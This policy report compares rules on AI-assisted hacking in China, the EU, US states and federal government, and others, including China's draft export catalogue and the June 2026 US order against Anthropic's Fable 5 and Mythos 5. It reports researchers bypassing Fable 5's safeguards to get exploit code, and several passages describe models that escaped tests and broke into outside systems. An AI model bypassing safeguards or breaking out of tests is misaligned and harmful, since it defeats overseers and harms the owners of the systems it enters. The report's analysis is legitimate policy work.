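Until a revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they export any technology on the draft list. 商务部 names three situations that require it:

- the exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling a patent;
- the exporter licenses technology from China for use abroad;
- the owner of the technology, or whoever actually controls it, becomes a foreign entity.

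The ministry can add others by notice, and exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October are also covered. The exporter states its identity, the recipient, the destination, the technology's intended use and the approximate value of the deal. The exporter itself decides whether its technology is on the list.

Token Runner stresses that registration is not a licence. Officials would learn from the form's main items that Yunhe is sending a model to a firm in São Paulo, and for what declared purpose, but those items don't include a test of whether the model can break into a network. The ministry says it wants to learn how much demand there is for such exports and to guard against potential risks, and the form suits the first aim better than the second.

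### An open-weight release

If Yunhe wanted to put its 2.4-trillion-parameter model on Hugging Face, the American site where developers share models, it would for now have to register the release as a licence for use abroad. The ministries exempt technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, but Yunhe's model isn't public yet. The registration form is poorly suited to such a release, because the model would be free and available to anyone with an internet connection.

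Under the draft catalogue, Yunhe would also need a licence, but the ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-source releases of AI technology. In most cases, a company could then export as soon as it had filed a report. Once the weights are public, the public-domain exemption lets anyone pass them on without the Chinese government's permission.

Hackers abroad therefore have the same access to the weights as they did before October. Rafael, a hypothetical thief in São Paulo, can still download them once they are released. Neither the registration nor the automatic licence requires Yunhe to test the model's hacking abilities before release or to make its refusals harder to remove.

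The rule does not affect Lin, because a download from a Chinese site is not an export. His difficulty is hardware. Yunhe's model needs about 1,200 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to four bits per parameter, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) estimates that the equipment for running the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. Lin can instead rent servers or pay a foreign company that hosts the public weights and checks its customers less closely than Yunhe would. He can also use a smaller model that fits on one good graphics card. The draft list does not cover such a model as a large model unless it ranks in the top ten or was trained on sensitive data.

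### The same model through an API

Now suppose Rafael opens an account with Yunhe and uses the model through its API. The spokesperson said the core question is whether restricted technology leaves China, and that giving foreigners access to a restricted model through an API, a website, an app or software sold as an online service does not count as exporting it. The spokesperson said the same of providing a lightweight version that runs on the customer's own device. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as the difference between using a service and receiving the technology underneath it.

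The table shows how the draft would treat each route by which a large model can reach a foreign user.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that were already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release of a restricted model | Licence, granted automatically |
| Restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
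| Restricted model through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Any model trained on core data | Export prohibited |

There is a sound safety argument for the API exemption, whether or not the ministries considered it. If the rules pushed foreign customers from hosted access to downloads, Yunhe could no longer monitor Rafael's use of the model or end his access.

Yunhe can watch what Rafael does, but it may not have to. If it sells its API only to foreigners, neither the Interim Measures nor the draft catalogue applies. Rafael could then ask a restricted model to find flaws in a Brazilian hospital's software, and neither set of Chinese rules would require Yunhe to notice. Whether it did would depend on its own terms of service and on the law where its customers live.

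The exemption does not help Lin, because he uses the domestic service through an account tied to his phone number. He would benefit only if he posed as a foreign customer and bought access to the less supervised version.

The draft would matter most to foreign buyers who want to run an unpublished model on their own servers. 荣 gives ERNIE 5.0 as an example of a closed model that can't claim the public-domain exemption. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to run such a model out of its maker's sight would have to persuade the ministry to license it. That is a real obstacle, but the service could instead download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.

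### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

Six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedure. One English version said the two companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like an approval. The Chinese wording in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) says only that the companies went through the registration formalities and completed their open release and overseas licensing.

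The evidence is better for MiniMax, which told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of certain recent and forthcoming models. The only evidence for DeepSeek is the post, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*.

Six days is enough time to record a name, a destination and a price, but it would be very short for a serious examination of what a frontier model can do to a computer network. An analyst at a large Chinese broker told 财联社 that the registrations made it clearer how general open models can be exported, and that foreign customers who had worried about the legal standing of Chinese models could now be more confident. If the analyst is right, the first effect of the new registration requirement was to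 encourage open releases.

The comment period closed on 15 November. Token Runner checked the ministry's pages on 28 October and found no amended draft or final catalogue. Under the announcement, the registration duty lasts until a final version takes effect.

### From the summer meetings to the draft

The draft is milder than some options officials had considered. Closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, open and closed, began in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, and the state planning agency took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

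Reuters reported the talks in July. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says officials had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the models under discussion included unreleased ones. Moonshot still uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day early. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, expressing surprise that Beijing still allowed it.

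In October the ministries chose fairly light controls on open releases and added none on hosted access. The spokesperson said the ministries had consulted the main companies beforehand. Those companies had obvious reasons to argue for this result, but nobody has published what they said.

### Why the ministries want the controls

Safety explains only part of the draft, though the ministry presents the AI items as a safety measure. Worry about hacking is clearly one motive. AsiaOne reports that the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos have alarmed officials in Beijing, and the prohibition on malware technology responds to that alarm. But the draft grants automatic licences for open weights, the form of release that leaves a provider with the least control afterwards. It requires closer review of a private transfer to one identified foreign company, even though a contract could at least govern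 that company's conduct.

A wish to keep valuable technology at home explains more of the list than concern about misuse does. The AI items are listed with solar cells and gene therapies, and they include chip design and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators. The spokesperson said that the ministries would remove technologies that were no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting commercial secrets but less sense for controlling weapons, since an old malware generator still works against a hospital that hasn't updated its software. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) make the commercial case openly, arguing that China used to import technology but now exports it too, so it has to prevent the outflow of its core technologies.

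荣 traces the new rules to Manus, a Chinese start-up whose AI agent became famous in 2025. The company moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it would not go ahead. The third situation on the registration list, in which control passes to a foreign entity, matches that sale and is unrelated to hacking.

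Others read the announcement as a reply to the United States. Token Runner calls it China's "answer" to American chip controls, because China proposes to control the know-how while the United States controls the hardware. The spokesperson denied that the revision was aimed at any country and pointed out that all the major economies control such technologies. It would be weak retaliation, since American firms could still use Chinese models through an API and download the open ones. Its value against the United States is probably that China would have a licensing system ready to tighten if the United States further restricts chips or access to its own models.

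These motives can coexist, and different officials may hold different ones. The mix matters for misuse because a ministry that mainly wants to protect trade secrets will consider its controls successful if no rival obtains those secrets, even if many criminals use the models that are already public.

### Whether China will restrict open weights

Graham Webster argued in August, two months before the announcement, that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which many observers took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster points out that the second of Xi's four views on AI development was to "ensure security and controllability". The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Xi's speech therefore shows that the leadership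 wants both openness and control, which Chinese officials have been saying about technology for years.

The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by a telephone call. Webster infers that officials thought the risk acceptable, because they allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Open models bring China considerable benefits. They put Chinese technology into products around the world and attract investors and talent. They also help with a shortage of chips, since a company that can't serve every customer while training its next model can let others run the current one. Jamestown similarly calls open weights a hedge against American export bans.

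Webster doubts that fear of dissidents with AI will change officials' minds, because China's identity checks and surveillance mean that anyone who used a private model to reach a large audience would probably leave a trail. He thinks a threat of hacking against Chinese interests could change their minds, but that it had not done so by August, when an American and British government assessment still rated the best Chinese models far behind in offensive hacking.

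The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. Surveillance that deters a dissident also works against Lin once he attacks a company in Guangzhou, but it doesn't stop Rafael from downloading the same weights in Brazil and attacking the same company from there. Permission is evidence only of what officials tolerated at the time. They may have misjudged the models or still been debating them.

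The October draft is consistent with Webster's view but doesn't prove it. The draft would require a licence for the strongest open models but grant it automatically, which a government that had settled on either openness or control would have little reason to do. Companies did not wait for the final text. By 22 October, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) had covered the proposal alongside a new downloadable model from Z.ai. If the catalogue takes effect as drafted, officials could later halt such releases by withdrawing the automatic licence, without changing the thresholds, but only for models whose weights nobody has yet published.

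## What the European Union, the United States and other states require

Chinese officials must approve a chatbot before the public can use it, but the standard test need not include any questions about hacking. In the European Union (EU), a company can launch a model without approval, but if the model is powerful enough, the company must assess and reduce the risk that it will help people attack computer systems.

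### The AI Act's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every provider of such a model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also write technical documentation and tell companies that build on the model what it can do. These duties do little to stop a thief from misusing a model. Heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold.

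The 2.4-trillion-parameter model from Yunhe, the fictional start-up, would just qualify, at about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. If Yunhe wants to offer the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Under Article 55 it must also test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and assess and reduce any systemic risk. It must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft.

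The preamble to the EU AI Act lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks to consider, but Article 55 does not mention hacking. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

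Signatories must examine four risks for every model with systemic risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "cyber offence". The Code defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, which includes making attacks much easier for people who could not manage them before, for instance by automating the search for flaws or the writing of exploits. One theft by Lin, the student, would not be a systemic risk, but a model that made thousands of students like him capable of such thefts probably would be.

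A signatory to the Code decides in advance which levels of capability would be dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches each one. Before release it tests the model, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In many cases it must also bring in outside evaluators. The Code's main weakness is that the company sets the danger levels itself, whereas China's filing test has a fixed pass mark. The Code still limits misuse better than the filing test, because a company that has measured its model's ability to take over a network will find it hard to explain to the AI Office why it did nothing about it.

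The Code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model was involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. The EU would therefore require Yunhe to run the same tests before uploading its weights to Hugging Face as before opening an API. Several safeguards that the Code suggests, such as filtering requests, monitoring users and limiting the API to vetted customers, work only with hosted access, but the Code also mentions withholding the weights at first. A small model trained specifically to write exploits could use far fewer than 10^25 operations in training,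 and would then avoid the heavier duties unless the Commission designated it as having systemic risk.

The Act doesn't require providers to identify their users. It also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private firm operates them. A contractor that built an attack agent for a European intelligence service would therefore have no obligations under the Act for that agent, much as a Chinese contractor has none under the Interim Measures.

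Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million for Yunhe, which has a turnover of perhaps €20 million and could close if fined that much.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reports that the Commission has opened three complaint channels: one for the public, one for companies that build on other firms' models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

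The whistleblowers may matter most, because the AI Office is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post", 第一财经 reported.

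The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it got its powers, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

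The visible enforcement so far consists of questions and a warning, which came quickly for a new regulator. A recall is a serious threat to a company that sells hosted access, but much less of one to a company that has published its weights. The public warning concerned models that had broken into systems on their own during tests. It is not yet clear how the AI Office would treat a provider whose customers keep using its model to break into systems.

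### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and many of the binding rules are state laws (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Three states have laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, so it would not cover Yunhe. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and address catastrophic risks, whether outsiders check the results and how they secure the model weights. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report with a summary of the risk assessment.

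The law's definition of a catastrophic risk leaves out most hacking. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts under the main clause only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If Rafael, the thief in São Paulo, used a model to break into a hospital network, guided it at every step and caused $20 million in damage, the sum would be far below the threshold. Even if the damage were $2 billion, his guidance would be a reason not to count the attack.

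Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework, so a developer that publicly promises to block exploit-writing and then quietly stops has broken the law, even though the law never required the promise. The drawback is that this rewards developers for promising less.

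New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The main improvement on California's law is the reporting deadline, which California sets at 15 days. The twelve-day difference matters if attackers are using a technique that works on several companies' models.

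Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find out whether a company's monitoring catches people like Rafael, which readers can't learn from a published framework.

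None of the three laws requires developers to identify their users. Congress could also override them. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) mentions a bipartisan draft from early June that would create a federal framework and temporarily displace certain state AI laws.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The US federal government has mostly asked companies to cooperate. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide how able a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The order also called for a voluntary framework, due by 1 August, under which developers would talk to the government before releasing models. It expressly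 disclaims any power to license models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Ten days after the order was signed, the government nevertheless demanded a licence for two models.

On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They phrased their prompts so that the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. A report of their findings reached the government.

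At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to export either model or transfer it to any foreign national anywhere. Letting someone use a model counted as a transfer, so Anthropic needed a licence even to give access to a Canadian engineer in its own San Francisco offices. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

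Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on the letter. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a particular export needs a licence, without publishing a rule. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. This letter was far broader than any earlier one.

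Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power it had apparently never used before. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds both grounds weak for an order this broad. It accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear a factual basis. But the rule on military intelligence concerns specific countries, and Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. Export law also defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name one.

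The most serious doubt concerns access through an API. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which the department still had on its website, it had told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. A bill then before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. (China's commerce ministry took the companies' side of this question in October, when it left API access out of its own draft controls.)

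Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026), it argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, that no safeguard in the industry can resist every bypass, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. It later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Older and weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, also found them, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration.

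Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could repeat the test, and within two days more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. If the result is right, the order didn't prevent anyone from doing what Amazon's researchers had done, because an attacker could have immediately switched to another model. The officials' better argument is that they were worried about what a wider bypass might release, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. But a narrow bypass is poor evidence that a wide one exists, and Anthropic knew of none.

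Politics may have played a part. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist in February. Just Security reports speculation that officials were singling Anthropic out, which is possible, though they soon made a milder request of OpenAI too.

The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, as DW also reported. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude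 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

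The order was poorly targeted as a measure against misuse. It covered both a Canadian nurse and a Russian intelligence officer, but its terms would have let a thief in Ohio keep using Fable 5. It did not affect Lin, because Anthropic does not offer its models in China. Defenders lost access to their strongest tool, some for two weeks and others for longer. The order did show that a government can cut off worldwide access to a hosted model in an evening.

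### Vetted access

The partial reopening on 26 June relied on a practice the companies had already adopted, giving the most dangerous abilities only to people they have checked. Anyone can use Anthropic's Fable 5, but its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as finding flaws in a program, and some that are probably innocent. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Security workers can apply to a verification programme that allows some of the blocked work, and Glasswing partners get Mythos 5. In February 2026, OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals verify their identity and companies can apply for whole teams.

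If Rafael asks Fable 5 to find a way into a hospital's patient database, the classifier blocks him. Claiming that the hospital hired him to test its security doesn't lift the block, because a person or company has to verify him outside the conversation. If he finds a phrasing that gets past the classifier, Anthropic can look for the pattern and close the gap, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

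China's identity check requires providers to know every user's name, but not what the user wants the tool for. Those running a vetted-access programme do ask about purpose, but only when a request is risky, and try to deny the tool to anyone without a good answer.

How well denying Rafael access works depends on what else he can get. He could buy a verified user's stolen password, take a job with a partner or, more simply, wait for other models to catch up. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese models, many of them open-weight, about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. Vetted access probably can't keep an ability from criminals for long, but it can give software makers a few months to find and repair flaws before criminals have an equally good tool. That is a real benefit if software makers use the time.

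No law requires developers to run vetted-access programmes. The EU's Code of Practice lists vetted API access as one safeguard among several, and a signatory may choose others. The closest thing to a legal requirement was Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which for four days let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to foreigners only through approved partners. SB 53 could also make a programme binding indirectly, because a developer that describes one in its published framework must carry it out until the framework is changed.

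Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a shared scale for rating bypasses, so that the next discovery does not cause the same confusion. The proposed scale has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. The scale would also be useful to governments if someone other than the companies did the scoring.

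### The White House accord

After June the administration went back to voluntary measures but did not publish all of them. In September a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the White House to release its framework for reviewing models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed the framework to write a law. Outsiders who cannot read the terms of a review can hardly judge whether it limits hacking.

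On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, whose place SpaceX takes in the later documents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control they accepted:

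- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity risks, in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. This clause responds to recent admissions by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models under test had broken out and entered other people's systems. Only the general reference to cybersecurity risks covers customers who intend to hack.

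The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. It originally set no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

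The auditors should at least start work about a year before Illinois requires them. Outsiders may learn for the first time how many hackers the companies' monitoring misses, provided the auditors publish what they find. If they report only to the board, the accord will be hard to distinguish from what careful companies were already doing.

The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre checked Fable 5's old and new safeguards in June and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Testers who answer to politicians may find it harder to tell them that a favoured company's model is dangerous or that a disfavoured company's model is safe.

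### Britain, South Korea and Russia

Britain has no general AI law and leaves AI to its existing regulators. The AI Security Institute, which ran the simulated network attack on Mythos Preview, tests models by agreement with their makers, and it helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The institute probably knows more about what models can do to a network than most regulators with legal powers, but it cannot stop a release. Britain also regulates its own hacking more openly than most countries do. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the intelligence services and police break into devices, normally with a warrant approved by a judge and by a minister or, for the police, a chief officer.

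South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to have a system for handling safety incidents. The Act doesn't single out hacking, and it exempts AI for national defence and security. The maximum fine is 30 million won, around $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's 2025 law relies on guidance, requests for information and publicity instead of penalties on companies.

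Russia has governed AI mainly through a national strategy, a voluntary code of ethics and temporary legal exemptions for pilot projects. At the start of 2026 it had no general AI statute and so no duty to test models for hacking ability. Its rules on website logins resemble China's. Since December 2023, Russian websites that let people log in must do so through a Russian phone number, the state's identity system or another Russian-owned login service. This makes users easier for the Russian police to trace, but it is of little use to a foreign victim if the police don't want to help. Russia's constitution also forbids extraditing its citizens.

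### Talks between Washington and Beijing

All these rules are limited by borders, but hackers can attack targets in other countries. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two sides have also discussed notifying each other of AI incidents, but discussion alone does not oblige either to do so.

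Notification would work best for accidents. After this summer's incidents, it is plausible that an agent could escape during an American company's tests and break into, say, a hospital in Chengdu. The Chinese would see an intrusion from American servers and might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A phone call could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding and help the hospital fix the security flaw.

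Governments would find it much harder to make the same call about deliberate hacking. If a contractor to the Ministry of State Security used an agent against an American ministry, a Chinese notification would amount to a confession, and the United States would be no more willing to disclose its own operations. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi did agree to set up a hotline on cybercrime, answer each other's requests for help and refrain from stealing trade secrets by hacking, but American officials later accused China of breaking the last promise. A notification agreement might therefore make AI accidents less dangerous but do little to reduce offensive use.

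### The regimes side by side

The table describes what the rules require on paper as of December 2026, including the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January. "Voluntary" marks practices that companies can stop without breaking a law.

| Regime | Test before release? | Covers help with hacking? | Covers open weights? | Must users be identified? | Must incidents be reported? | Is the state's own use exempt? |
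|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, with official approval, for public services | Not by name in the filing test; general bans on illegal use | Registration for exports on the draft list; no hacking test | Yes | Yes, illegal content and illegal users; no fixed deadline | Provider rules omit any use not offered to the public |
| European Union | Yes, by the provider, for models with systemic risk | Yes, through the Code of Practice | Yes, if systemic risk | No | Yes; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Yes, if exclusively for defence or national security |
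| California, New York, Illinois | Large developers assess and publish; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Mainly catastrophic attacks | Yes, above the size thresholds | No | Yes; 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Duties fall on developers, not on government users |
| US federal government | Voluntary | Yes, in a classified test | No standing duty | No | Voluntary | No general duty to be exempt from |
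| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Yes, in the institute's tests | No duty | No | No general AI duty | No AI duty; state hacking needs a warrant |
| South Korea | Risk assessment above 10^26 operations | Not by name | Yes, above the threshold | No | Developers need a system for handling them | Yes, for defence and security |
| Russia (early 2026) | No general duty | Only through criminal law | No | Yes, on Russian sites with a login | No general AI duty | No AI duty to be exempt from |

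## Enforcement records and company disclosures in China

The gaps in China's filing test would matter less if officials still took action against providers that help hackers. They publish a lot about their inspections, campaigns and penalties, but almost none of it concerns people who use a model to break into computers.

### Filings and campaigns

By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications or functions built on filed models, according to CAC figures cited in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026).

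These totals show that the CAC has brought a large industry into its system, but not how strictly it reviews applicants. The CAC publishes lists of approved services, which don't reveal how many applicants failed. Some local governments also pay companies to file, so they have little reason to want applications rejected. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

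In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Officials first looked for unfiled services, apps that undress people in photographs or clone their faces and voices without consent, poorly managed training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. They then targeted the use of AI for rumours, pornography, impersonation, paid posting and content that harms minors. In June the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 items of content and acted against 3,700 accounts. "Dealt with" can mean anything from an order to fix a fault to removal from an app store, so the total doesn't show how many products were removed or how many companies were fined.

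The CAC named weak safety management among its targets, but not hacking. That category could cover a provider that never checks what its users are trying to do, though the CAC's totals don't count such cases separately. Enforcement intensified in 2026, which China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

Chinese police run their own inspections of AI applications. In the first half of 2026 they tested more than 1,500 applications and had more than 30,000 "information security" risks corrected, about 20 per application, according to Beijing Daily's *公安部：发现整改百万余个网络安全隐患* (2026). The police distinguish information security from network security and data security, and usually use the term for content that circulates online. Most of the 30,000 risks were therefore probably content problems, though the police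 gave no breakdown.

In September the Ministry of Public Security (2026) published ten example cases in *公安机关深入开展“护网—2026”专项工作*. Officials chose them for publicity, and they are a tiny selection, since the ministry had handled 38,000 administrative cases that year against organisations that failed to protect networks, data or personal information. The table sorts the ten cases by main harm and lists them alongside the targets of the CAC's 2025 campaign.

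| Harm | Named target of the CAC's 2025 campaign? | Police example cases, September 2026 |
|---|---|---:|
| Missing AI labels | Yes | 0 |
| Rumours and other banned content | Yes | 0 |
| Fraud, impersonation and gambling | Yes, impersonation | 2 |
| Harm to minors | Yes | 0 |
| Privacy and data protection | Yes, cloned faces and voices | 6 |
| Insecure equipment | No | 1 |
| Hacking by an individual | No | 1 |
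| A provider's help with hacking | No | 0 |

AI does not appear in any of the ten case headings. The six privacy and data cases include a mini-program that leaked data, a ticket system with a hidden administrator account and an amusement park that let visitors in only by face recognition. In the two cases listed under fraud and gambling, criminals had hijacked a badly protected system, once to send 140,000 gambling messages and once to make scam calls. In both cases, the police penalised the system's owner.

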